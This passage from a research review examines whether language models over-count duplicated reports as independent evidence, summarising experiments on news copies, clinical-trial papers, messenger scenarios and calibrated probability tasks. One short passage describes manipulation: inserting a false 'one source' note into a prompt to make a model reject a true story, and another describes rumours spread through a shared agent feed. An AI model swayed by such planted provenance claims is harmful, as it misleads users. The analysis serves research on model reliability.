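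The experiments also used different measures. Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities, and a copy can raise the probability of an answer without changing the model's answer. Ross and colleagues counted only correct answers, so they would have missed this. They cite an earlier experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a document left accuracy unchanged but altered which documents the model credited for its answer.

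However, the measure cannot be the whole explanation, because copies also change complete answers when the sources take two sides. Naphade counted reversed answers, and Liu and colleagues tested copying on contested claims and questions. Four copies of one side's text raised the probability that a model chose that side by 9 to 52 percentage points across six models. When three of the models wrote an answer and a sentence of explanation, copying shifted the opening "yes" or "no" by 16 to 21 points.

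The absence of a rival answer probably matters most. A model that fails to find an answer in a passage is likely to fail again when it rereads the passage. But if it finds two answers, it must choose between them, and repetition can influence that choice. This explanation remains an inference because Ross and colleagues did not add rival answers to their questions. If it is correct, duplicates in search results are mostly harmless when all the documents agree on a correct fact, but can decide the answer when the documents disagree.

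More varied search results may not always help. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) notes that studies in different settings have reached different conclusions about this. Ross and colleagues used only documents that contained the right answer, but a real search for variety may also return pages that are irrelevant or wrong.

### When following the larger side is correct

A model can be right to shift towards the side with more documents. Suppose four documents support a claim and one opposes it, and each is 65% reliable. If all five are independent, the supporting side is ahead by three reports, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the claim a probability of 0.865. If the four are copies of one document, each side has only one report and the probability should stay at 0.5. A model that answers 0.75 gives the extra documents too little weight in the first case and too much in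 the second, even though it may have read the same text in both.

The majority rule that Jin and colleagues described could therefore be sensible or badly mistaken, depending on where the passages came from. The same applies to the reversed answers in GroupQA, since a model that changes its answer to a contested question after reading several separate arguments may be responding correctly. The comparison with paraphrases is more informative because a faithful paraphrase adds no evidence. But Naphade had removed the web addresses and dates, and differently worded paragraphs can easily look like separate reports.

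The repeated table in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues is much stronger evidence of over-counting, because the same user's name appeared above both copies. But the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat independent reports. In the version with two users, the tables were also identical, and the prompt did not say how either user had learned Sarah Kim's date of birth.

If the two sources had found the date independently, their agreement would be strong evidence, because people who make unrelated mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong date. It could justify a change even larger than the models' 34-point change. If one source had copied the other, the change should have been close to zero.

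## Experiments that separate copies from independent reports

Schuster and colleagues did not specify whether their two social media users shared a source. To test whether models discount copies, researchers must keep the number of reports constant and vary whether they come from the same source. The prompt must also include enough information for a reader to tell the difference.

### Three outlets with the same sentence

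Metales and colleagues asked four models to act as fact-checkers. Each prompt contained some news reports and a claim, which the model had to label true or false. Each report was a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", under the name of an invented newspaper. Ta Tasken is an invented person, and without any report the models accepted at most 1% of such claims.

The main results come from 80 false claims about invented people. These claims were false only because the researchers had made up different answers, and nothing in the prompt indicated this. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The experiment therefore measures how easily reports persuade a judge, and has little to do with how well the judge spots lies.

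Two of the judges, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), are small enough to run on a good home computer. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are larger commercial models from Google. None of the four is among the leading models of late 2026. The table shows the percentage of the 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
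|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Five copies, five outlets | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |

When given three copies of a report instead of one, Llama switched to "true" on 52 claims and never switched away from it. phi4 did the same on 55. Gemini Pro switched to "true" on 22 claims and away from it on 12, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Gemini Flash answered "true" to almost every claim after one report, so extra copies could change few of its answers.

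These percentages count the claims a judge called true and do not measure how confident it was in each one. The jump from 21% to 90% could reflect a small or large change in phi4's confidence. If its confidence in most of the claims was just under one half after a single report, a slight rise would have changed many of its answers to "true". The forced choice alone does not explain the jump, however. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as a third answer, phi4 chose "true" for 33% of the claims after one report and for 96% after three copies.

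Copies had much less influence when a claim contradicted a well-known fact. phi4 accepted 7% of such claims without any report and 24% with three copies of a report. Gemini Pro accepted 6% and 16%, respectively.

Three reporters who each checked a birth register could easily write the same short sentence, so the rise from one report to three does not by itself prove over-counting. The version with one outlet is stronger evidence, because a newspaper that prints the same sentence three times has made only one report. Phi4 accepted 62% of the claims in this version, three times its rate for a single report. Llama accepted none of them, so it seems to have responded to the number of newspaper names.

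Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words and 76% of claims when the reports were identical. The prompt contained no sign of separate work except the different wording, which would justify the higher rate if it meant that three people had looked into the matter. Llama showed the opposite preference, accepting 71% of claims when the reports were identical and 34% when they were reworded.

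When the researchers replaced the invented newspapers with Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance of identical reports fell from 90% to 55% in phi4 and from 76% to 50% in Gemini Pro. Acceptance of reworded reports stayed at 95% or more in both models. One possible explanation for the drop is that three rival news organisations would normally write their own sentences, so identical text under their names looks odd.

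Ten copies persuaded Llama and phi4 less than three did. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Metales and colleagues mixed three copies with seven reports about other subjects. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so length does not explain its drop. Llama accepted only 40%, so length may fully explain its drop. On some prompts with many reports, phi4 reasoned until it ran out of space without reaching a verdict, and the researchers counted those answers as not accepting the claim. Leaving them out raises phi4's figure for ten copies from 50% to 61%, still far below 90%.

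Perhaps phi4 treats ten identical sentences as a sign of unreliability, but nobody has tested that. An experiment that compared a single report only with ten copies would have found a much smaller effect in these two judges than an experiment that used three copies.

### Telling the judge where the reports came from

A stricter test by Metales and colleagues kept the three identical reports and changed only the information about their origin. In one version, they added a false note that the reports were independent. In another, they added a note that all three were reprints of the same wire story and so "one source, not 3". A third version had no note, only a table that listed the same wire-story number beside every outlet.

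| Prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report, no note | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, no note | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Three copies, note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, table showing one wire story | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

The two notes contradict each other, but Llama and phi4 accepted almost the same share of claims under both. This is better evidence of over-counting than the rise in acceptance from one report to three, because the one-source note makes clear that the reports share a source. A reader who believed that note should have accepted claims at the single-report rate, which was 6% for Llama and 21% for phi4, but both models still accepted more than 70%.

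Llama and Gemini Flash responded more to the plain table than to the explicit note, and phi4 responded to neither. Metales and colleagues conclude that a note does not protect judges like Llama and phi4 against copies. They then tested a system that removes copies before the reports reach the judge.

Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims under the one-source note. The note is a reason to ignore only the second and third reports, so a model that counted correctly would accept about as many claims as it does after a single report. Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the same claims after one report. Under the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it could reject an accurate story because someone had correctly labelled it as coming from one source.

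The same thing happened in a milder form with reworded reports. A note that they were rewrites of one story cut Gemini Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, again below its level for a single report. The false note that identical copies were independent did not raise its acceptance of them, so the model acted on information about the reports' origins only when that information was a reason for doubt.

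Part of the total rejection comes from the true-or-false format. When "unsure" was also an option, Gemini Pro rated 11% of the claims true after one unlabelled report and answered "unsure" for the rest. With the one-source note, it answered "unsure" for all of them. The note therefore lowered acceptance by 11 points in this version, compared with 64 in the true-or-false version. This means Gemini Pro had not judged the claims false, although it still accepted fewer of them with the note than after one unlabelled report.

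Gemini Pro's doubt is defensible, because people who point out that several reports are reprints usually mean to cast suspicion on the story, and a human fact-checker might become doubtful too. But if a search system attached such notes automatically, they would not signal suspicion, and Gemini Pro would presumably still doubt the story.

Notes about where reports came from also create a security problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claim about the origin of evidence can change the weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim, so anyone who controls the text can manipulate that weight. With a judge like Gemini Pro, someone could suppress a true story just by getting a false note into the prompt saying that the reports all came from one source.

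### One migraine trial, two papers

Copied news stories mostly repeat each other's words, but medical reports that share a source can look quite different. Researchers who run a clinical trial often publish the main result first and then further papers on side effects, subgroups of patients or longer follow-up. Each paper may contain something new, but they all depend on the same patients. If by chance the patients who received the drug would have improved anyway, every paper from that trial will share the error.

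*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take into account that several papers can come from one study. It cites the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, which advises reviewers to link all the papers from one study while keeping the useful information in each.

One case concerns the claim that erenumab, a drug meant to prevent migraines, reduces their frequency in adults compared with a placebo. The first piece of evidence was the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. The second was either a later analysis of the STRIVE patients or the main paper from ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug. The prompts included titles and trial registration numbers, which showed whether both papers came from the same trial.

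In the recognition task, the model saw the STRIVE paper and both candidates and had to choose which candidate added independent evidence. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, chose ARISE in all ten calls, five with the candidates in each order.

In the second task, which used fresh conversations, the model received the STRIVE paper with one added paper and filled in a form about how well the evidence supported the claim. One field recorded whether the added paper was independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 ticked this field for the later STRIVE analysis in all five calls.

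GPT-5.5 did the same in two other cases, on an asthma drug and on a class of kidney drugs, again after scoring perfectly on the recognition task. But when Krishna and colleagues added an exact repeat of the first paper's text, the model treated it as a duplicate or as no change in all 45 calls, which covered nine medical claims.

The experiment does not quite establish that GPT-5.5 knew the two STRIVE papers were related and counted them twice anyway, because the two tasks differ in more than their purpose. The recognition prompt defined independence and explicitly excluded follow-up papers from the same trial. The form had a field for independent corroboration, but its instructions never defined the term, so GPT-5.5 may have ticked the field to record that a further, different passage supported the claim. Choosing the more independent of two papers is also easier than judging one paper on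 its own.

A more direct test would be to ask a model about the lineage first and then have it fill in the form in the same conversation. Krishna and colleagues note that this would need a separate experiment.

For two further cases, on early HIV treatment and on lung cancer, they put the rule in the prompt, telling the models to group papers by trial before judging the evidence and not to count several papers from one trial as independent corroboration. The table shows how many of five calls marked a same-trial paper as independent.

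| Model | HIV, no instruction | HIV, with instruction | Lung cancer, no instruction | Lung cancer, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 5 | no valid answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | no valid answers | no valid answers | 5 | 0 |

The instruction did not make GPT-5.5 overcautious, since it still marked the papers from separate trials as independent in all five calls for each case. It did better than Gemini Pro had with the one-source note, but the grouping instruction was also much more precise, with wording that allowed papers from one trial to add detail and papers from another trial to still count.

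In the kidney case, stating the rule in general terms, without naming the papers it applied to, was enough to stop GPT-5.5's error. This fits the suspicion that the model could apply the rule but did not by default. The default still matters, because someone who asks an assistant whether a migraine drug works is unlikely to define independent evidence in the question.

Qwen3-4B is a clearer case of a model that can identify lineage but does not use it. It chose the independent trial in every recognition call for the HIV and lung cancer cases. Yet it marked the same-trial papers as independent with or without the instruction, and in the kidney case it did so even when the prompt stated that the two papers came from one trial. It also marked every independent trial as independent, so its answers in this field carried no information about lineage.

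These results come from very few cases. Only five of the study's 14 medical claims test lineage alone, and Krishna and colleagues rightly treat the repeated calls as a check on whether an answer is stable. GPT-5.5's 15 errors in 15 calls come from three cases, so they should not be counted as 15 separate findings. The form was also demanding, since every quotation had to match the paper exactly. GPT-5.5 produced valid answers in all 550 of its planned calls, but the four smaller models managed only 395 to 480, which is why the table has gaps.

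The experiment measures how GPT-5.5 labeled the second STRIVE paper, but it does not show how much that paper raised the model's confidence. A model could mislabel the paper and still give it a reasonable weight. The form also asked for a support score from 0 to 100, but Krishna and colleagues did not use it as their main measure because a later paper from the same trial can legitimately add information.

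### Repeated messages, extra messengers and separate records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured choices instead of labels, and on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and ran them on 13 models. In a typical scenario, a trusted record gives the location of an office's reference binder at 10:00. Messages then arrive about a later piece of evidence, such as a photograph or a log entry, and the model must choose whether the binder was in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00.

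The messengers only pass on what a record contains, and the prompt makes clear which record each message comes from. This allowed Zhang and colleagues to build up the evidence one step at a time:

- One messenger passes on a record once.
- The same messenger passes it on twice.
- Two messengers each pass on that one record.
- Two messengers pass on two separate records.

The last two versions have the same number of messages and messengers and differ only in lineage. The next table shows how much the model's choices changed from one version to the next, in percentage points, across the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column comes from separate requests in which the models had to match messages to their records and describe how clearly each record identified its subject.

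| Model | Same messenger repeats the message | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record | Records identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 97.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 100% |
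| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.0 | −0.4 | 8.8 | 78.9% |

The evidence in these scenarios doesn't establish where the binder is, so no single choice is correct, and Zhang and colleagues scored only how far the choices moved. Comparing this study with their own, Shao and colleagues say it contrasts shared and separate lineage without an exact target.

In two of the columns, however, the change should be close to zero, because the repeated message and the second messenger's message are both copies. GPT-5.4 comes very close to this, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave noticeable weight to a repeat. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices 23 points in the opposite direction from a separate record, as if hearing the message again had made it less credible. That is also an error, but it would be hard to call it over-counting.

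The separate record has no such target. It should carry some weight, but whether it should change a choice depends on how much the reader trusts the earlier record and the people who produced the new ones.

A separate record moved all seven models in the table further in its direction than a repeat or an extra messenger did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 did much worse, ignoring a plain statement that the reports they were given shared a source. Most of the seven models are newer or larger than those two, and their scenarios describe the path of each message in detail, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. A real search result would rarely contain such a description.

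#### What a weak response to independence can mean

In a second set of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the reports drew on separate or shared evidence, along with how clear the evidence was and the original observers' past record. Both observers had been right in either seven or four of eight earlier cases. The effect of separate rather than shared evidence ranged from 70 points in GPT-5.4 and 55 in Claude Opus 4.7 down to 0.7 in GPT-6 Sol and 0.4 in Qwen3.8-27B.

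The near-zero effect for GPT-6 Sol can be read more favourably than as a failure to use lineage. The model's choices moved by 94 points when both observers had the better record instead of the worse one. Such a large response to a change that affected both observers equally makes sense only if their reports agreed. If the binder can be in only two places, an observer who is right half the time provides no information, and neither do two such observers who agree. An observer who is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds of the reported place by 7, and two independent observers who agree multiply them by 49.

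A reader who picks the likelier cabinet would ignore the poor observers and might follow the good ones after a single report. Whether the reports were independent would affect her choice only if the earlier record outweighed one good report but not two. GPT-6 Sol's small effect is therefore compatible with sound judgement, and its 42-point response in the step-by-step comparison shows that it can take into account where reports come from.

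Qwen3.8-27B has almost the same score for a different reason. Its choices moved by less than a point whatever the researchers changed in this design, including the observers' past records. It had identified which messages came from which record in every request, but did not use this lineage in these scenarios. Lineage did affect its choices in the other comparison, where a separate record moved them by 20 points.

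GPT-5.4's 70 points may not be a sign of better judgement. The observers' past records moved its choices by only 11 points, and the effect of independence was nearly as large for observers who had been right half the time as for those who had been right seven times in eight. When there are only two possible answers, agreement between observers who are right half the time should carry no weight, however independent they are. In Claude Opus 4.7, independence had a larger effect for the poor observers than for the good ones. These models seem to have learned that separate sources are worth more than shared ones, but they don't seem to combine this properly with how good the sources are.

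When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, most of these differences disappeared, and the stronger models chose correctly in about 97% to 100% of cases. How a model weighs lineage therefore matters mainly when no such record settles the question.

#### Restating the lineage and adding a rule

If a model identifies lineage but gives it little weight, a prompt that draws attention to lineage might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models with all 500 scenarios by adding text just before the question. The added text was either irrelevant text of similar length, a prose restatement of the facts about sources and lineage, the same facts arranged as a ledger, or the ledger with a rule. Part of the rule was that repeated reports from the same evidence are not independent corroboration.

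The table shows how much a separate record moved each model's choices, compared with a second messenger who passed on the same record.

| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0 | 30.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

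Restating the facts in prose reduced the effect of lineage in all three models, by 14 to 21 points. The reason is unclear. Adding the rule to the ledger raised the effect by about 20 points in each model, which at first suggests that the models needed a rule.

This is less impressive because meaningless filler also raised the effect in Qwen3.6-27B, from 28.6 to 42.6 points, almost as high as the ledger and rule together. The version with the rule was far ahead of the one with filler only in the smallest model. The researchers had also planned their main statistical tests around source reliability and text order, so the lineage figures are a secondary result.

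The benefit was much clearer for source reliability. When the two observers disagreed, swapping their past records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1 point with the original prompt, but by 26 points after the restatement and 64 with the ledger and rule. Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the swap in any version, although the rule had a large effect on how it used lineage. An instruction that improves a judgement in one model may therefore not improve it in another.

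The rule also failed to stop the models from giving credit to an extra messenger with the same record, although it nearly forbade this. The extra message moved the three models' choices by 8.0, 6.6 and 15.6 points with the original prompt, and by 8.2, 13.6 and 17.4 points with the ledger and rule. The rule led the models to give more weight to separate evidence, but they still gave some weight to copies.

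## Experiments with a known correct probability: is the model's confidence right?

Shao and colleagues gave language models a task with a correct answer, like the container game Enke and Zimmermann used with people. Zhang and colleagues had no correct answer to judge their models' choices against. Shao and colleagues registered their plan on 28 October 2026, before the main run. Their paper is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review.

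### Six reports about one hidden fact

The cases use the yes-or-no model that gives the exact weights. The hidden state is 1 or 0, and each of two sources passes on its reading in three reports, such as "The state is 1." A single report is again 65% reliable. There are 744 cases at each of the four levels of dependence, or 2,976 in all.

The prompt gives everything the model needs to calculate the answer, including the probability of state 1 before any report arrives (25%, 50% or 75%), how often a source's reading is right, how often a report flips that reading, the dependence, and the source of each report. The model answers with one number, its probability that the state is 1.

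In one prompt printed in the paper, the starting probability is 50% and the dependence is 0.3. All three reports from one source favour 1, and so do two of the three from the other source. The three matching reports together count as 1.702 independent reports favouring 1, and the split reports count as one, so the correct answer is 0.84. Counting all six reports in full would give 0.92. Using only the earliest report from each source would give 0.775, because both of those favour 1. If the dissenting report had come first, the same method would have given 0.5.

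Shao and colleagues score an answer by its squared distance from the correct probability. If b is the correct probability and q is the model's answer, then

expected squared error against the true state = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

Nobody can remove the first term, because the evidence leaves the state uncertain. The second term comes from the model's own error. If the correct probability is 0.65 and a model answers 0.86, the two terms are about 0.228 and 0.044.

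This score penalises ignoring evidence as well as poor calibration. A model that ignored all six reports and always repeated the starting probability would be well calibrated, since the state is 1 in a quarter of the cases that start at 25%, but it would still score badly.

### What the models answered without instructions

The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, answered the same cases but were also asked not to show their reasoning. The table shows how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, where 1 is the weight of one independent report.

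| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

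Opus came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two of the 2,976 cases, and Sol in all but one. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and Luna gave them too little. At a dependence of 0.3, the average weight across the four models was 1.679, almost exactly right, although Haiku and Luna were far off. In the registered test, which also used a four-model average, the models adapted their weights to the dependence, mainly because Opus and Sol did. The results for individual models are descriptive.

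Haiku's weight of 2.914 at full dependence corresponds to a probability of about 0.86, where 0.65 is correct. This is close to the 0.865 that would be correct for three independent reports. But the weight is a fitted summary, and Haiku never faced exactly this choice, because at full dependence each source's three reports always match, so the two sources either agree or cancel out. For six agreeing reports and even starting odds, the fit gives 0.97, where 0.775 is correct.

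Haiku's individual answers varied a great deal around this fit. At full dependence, it came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 418 of the 744 cases. In 330 of these cases the sources cancelled out, so the starting probability was correct. Even if Haiku got all 330 right, it must also have been right in at least 88 of the other 414. The fitted weight therefore averages some correct answers with some very overconfident ones. A few answers were above 0.999 or below 0.001, although the correct probability was always between 0.002 and 0.998. Capping those answers less tightly raises Haiku's fitted weight at a dependence of 0.3 from 2.640 to 2.960.

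Only part of Haiku's excess weight comes from over-counting. Even with a dependence of 0, when every report should count in full, Haiku gave three reports a weight of 3.9, about 1.3 times the correct weight. That ratio rose to about 2.9 at full dependence, and the rise is the sign of over-counting. The rest of the excess looks like a general tendency to answer too confidently.

Luna mostly stayed near the starting probability, which it repeated in 1,578 of 2,972 valid answers. On the log-odds scale, its answers moved about 28% as far as the evidence warranted. At full dependence, its average squared error was 0.029, nearly the same as Haiku's 0.031, but the two models would mislead someone relying on their answers in very different ways. Haiku was more confident than the reports could support, and Luna left most of their information unused.

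#### Copies, and the effect of reasoning

In 240 of the cases, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of an earlier report from the same source, and labelled it as such. Opus and Sol gave the copy and the paraphrase no weight, while a new report from the same source moved their answers by the correct amount. Haiku also distinguished new reports from copies, but too strongly. At a dependence of 0.6, replacing a copy with a new report moved its answer 2.8 times as far as it should have. Luna's results were too noisy to interpret.

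The gap between the models may come as much from their settings as from the models themselves. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering. Haiku ran with its thinking mode off, though it could write out some working, and Luna ran with no reasoning and averaged about 18 tokens (word fragments) per answer. In a later test on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues asked for the number alone. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its correct answers fell from 375 to 75. Sol's output stayed about the same length, and it was still correct in 996 of 997 valid answers. Nobody has run Luna on these cases with reasoning on.

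Because the prompt gives every rule, the task is also largely a calculation. The near-perfect scores show that Opus and Sol can do it, but search results don't come with a figure, such as 0.3, for how much the sources depend on each other. A model may also fail to apply a distinction it is able to make. GPT-5.5 could identify which migraine paper came from a separate trial, but it did not use this distinction when it filled in a form about the evidence.

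### When a count-once instruction helps

Shao and colleagues then repeated all the cases with a count-once instruction. They told the model to use only each source's earliest report, treat it as 65% reliable and ignore the source's other lines, which stayed in the prompt. The table shows the average squared distance from the correct probability, without and with the instruction.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
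|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.036 → 0.033 | 0.028 → 0.024 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.097 → 0.019 |
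| Gemma-3-27B | 0.025 → 0.050 | 0.029 → 0.030 | 0.042 → 0.029 | 0.084 → 0.041 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. At a dependence of 0, this added 0.044 to their error, about a third of the unavoidable error at that level. The six reports err independently there, so a model that follows the instruction loses four good pieces of evidence. If all six agree and the starting odds are even, the correct answer is 0.976, but such a model answers 0.775. If Opus and Sol had used the answers they gave under the instruction to pick the more likely state, they would have been wrong about 7 more times in every 100.

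The instruction was at fault, since both models had weighed the same reports almost perfectly without it. "Count each source once" is harmless for exact reprints, and at full dependence it made neither Opus nor Sol less accurate. Someone thinking of reprinted wire stories would therefore probably see no problem with it. But for several papers from one clinical trial, which share their patients but report different results, the same wording would discard real evidence.

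Haiku followed the instruction nearly as closely, but this increased its error at dependences up to 0.3 and reduced it from 0.6 onwards. Without the instruction, Haiku's error grew as dependence rose, because it didn't discount the repeated evidence enough. Following the instruction replaced this error with the rule's own, which falls from 0.044 at a dependence of 0 to zero at 1.

Luna improved at a dependence of 0, although it rarely followed the rule. Of the 1,639 cases where the rule's answer differed from the starting probability, Luna gave the rule's answer in only 4. The instruction seems only to have made Luna move away from the starting probability somewhat more often, usually in the right direction. Luna's gains at the other levels are small enough to be due to chance.

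Ranking these four models by how often they followed the rule would therefore put them in the wrong order. The model that followed it most often lost the most accuracy when the reports were independent, and only the model that followed it least often became more accurate. Similarly, among the open-weight models, Qwen rarely gave the exact answer the rule prescribed, but its error at full dependence fell by four-fifths.

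A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may still add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. It did almost no damage, raising no main model's average error by more than 0.0002 at any level. But it also helped Haiku much less at full dependence, evidently because it gave a reminder rather than a procedure. It reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

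Listing the reports under their sources, with no instruction, had little effect on average across the four main models. It cut Qwen's error at full dependence from 0.097 to 0.062 but nearly doubled Gemma's, from 0.084 to 0.166. Gemma may have read three matching lines under one heading as especially strong support, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

### When the prompt leaves out the numbers

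Shao and colleagues also ran a version of the test that is closer to ordinary use. For 998 of the cases, they withheld the numbers for the dependence and the two error rates behind it. The prompt still gave the starting probability, the 65% reliability and the source of each report, but it described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. The next table shows the weights the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source when the dependence was described as moderate or high.

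| Model | "Moderate" (0.3) | "High" (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight with all the numbers | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.857 | 1.358 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.714 | 1.234 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.279 | 2.204 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.303 | 0.273 |

Opus and Sol matched the full-information probability in all 998 cases when they had the numbers, but in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively, without them. A different answer may still be reasonable, because the prompt didn't say that "moderate" meant 0.3. Their average weights stayed close to the correct ones, and both models gave agreeing reports clearly less weight when the dependence was high than when it was moderate. They can apparently discount a shared source by a sensible amount without a formula.

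Haiku hardly distinguished the two levels and still gave agreeing reports too much weight. Luna moved even less from the starting probability than before.

Shao and colleagues added this version after seeing their main results and treat it as exploratory. Opus and Haiku also answered it through a different service. In a check on 200 other prompts, Haiku's answers through the two services were within 0.001 of each other only 102 times. More importantly, the prompt still included each report's source, its reliability and a description of the dependence in words, information that a search assistant usually lacks.

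### Several agents, one body of evidence

Shao and colleagues compare their test with four other projects, none of them peer-reviewed, that measure models against a calculated or rational answer. *Copies or Sources?*, by Gao and colleagues, is a preprint from October 2026. *When Repetition Becomes Evidence* and *Deliberation with Overlapping Evidence* are anonymous submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. GullibleBench is a software test and dataset that Eliaz released in August 2026.

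According to Shao and colleagues, these projects mostly use repeats that add no information, and their results vary with the model and the setting. *When Repetition Becomes Evidence* reports over-counting in systems where several agents answer from retrieved documents. A test built only from repeats that add no information can reveal over-counting, but it will make a count-once rule look as if it has no drawbacks.

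Gao and colleagues found that adding statements about where reports came from had the small drawback of also reducing the influence of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. A reduction of 0.12 would lower a probability of 65% to about 62%. The effect resembles Gemini Pro's response to the one-source note but is much weaker.

Systems with several agents can count the same evidence twice in many ways. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a design in which each agent answers a question, reads a summary of what all the agents said in the previous round, and answers again. Suppose one agent has read a wire story and persuades two others with it. The next summary will show three agents who agree, and the first agent may take the other two's agreement as confirmation of its own report. The summary covers only the latest round, which shortens the text but doesn't prevent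 this double counting.

A final judge may not catch the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared one feed of messages, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether the system took a majority vote or used a judge that could see the original material. The danger is that every agent relies on the same unverified link between true facts, while each explains it differently. But the rate does not show how much of the acceptance came from counting agents, since each agent might have found the rumour convincing on its own.

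*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated repetition more cleanly. Its agents moved through a network of linked evidence, and the experimenters added paths to the same evidence without changing its content. The added paths shifted agents' judgements more in some models than in others, in line with the mixed results elsewhere. In every agent tested without further training, adding supporting paths increased the share of repeated visits, so an agent can create its own repetition by going back to evidence it has already seen.

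Agents may also share errors without sharing documents. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) describes three agents, all running Qwen2.5-14B with different role prompts, that solved 100 school mathematics questions. Their explanations scored 2.17 on a measure where three unrelated explanations would score 3. This similarity does not prove that the agents share errors, since three correct solutions to the same problem will also look alike. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper cited by Shao and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. It found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies. Replacing one of the three agents with another company's model may therefore add less independence than it appears to.

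### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

These experiments measure confidence in different ways. Shao and colleagues used *stated confidence*, the number a model writes when asked how likely something is. Schuster and colleagues used *answer probabilities*, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word before producing one. A model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.9 but, if asked, write that it is 70% sure. Schuster and colleagues found that answer probability rose by 30 points after they repeated a table, but the models' stated confidence would not necessarily have risen by the same amount.

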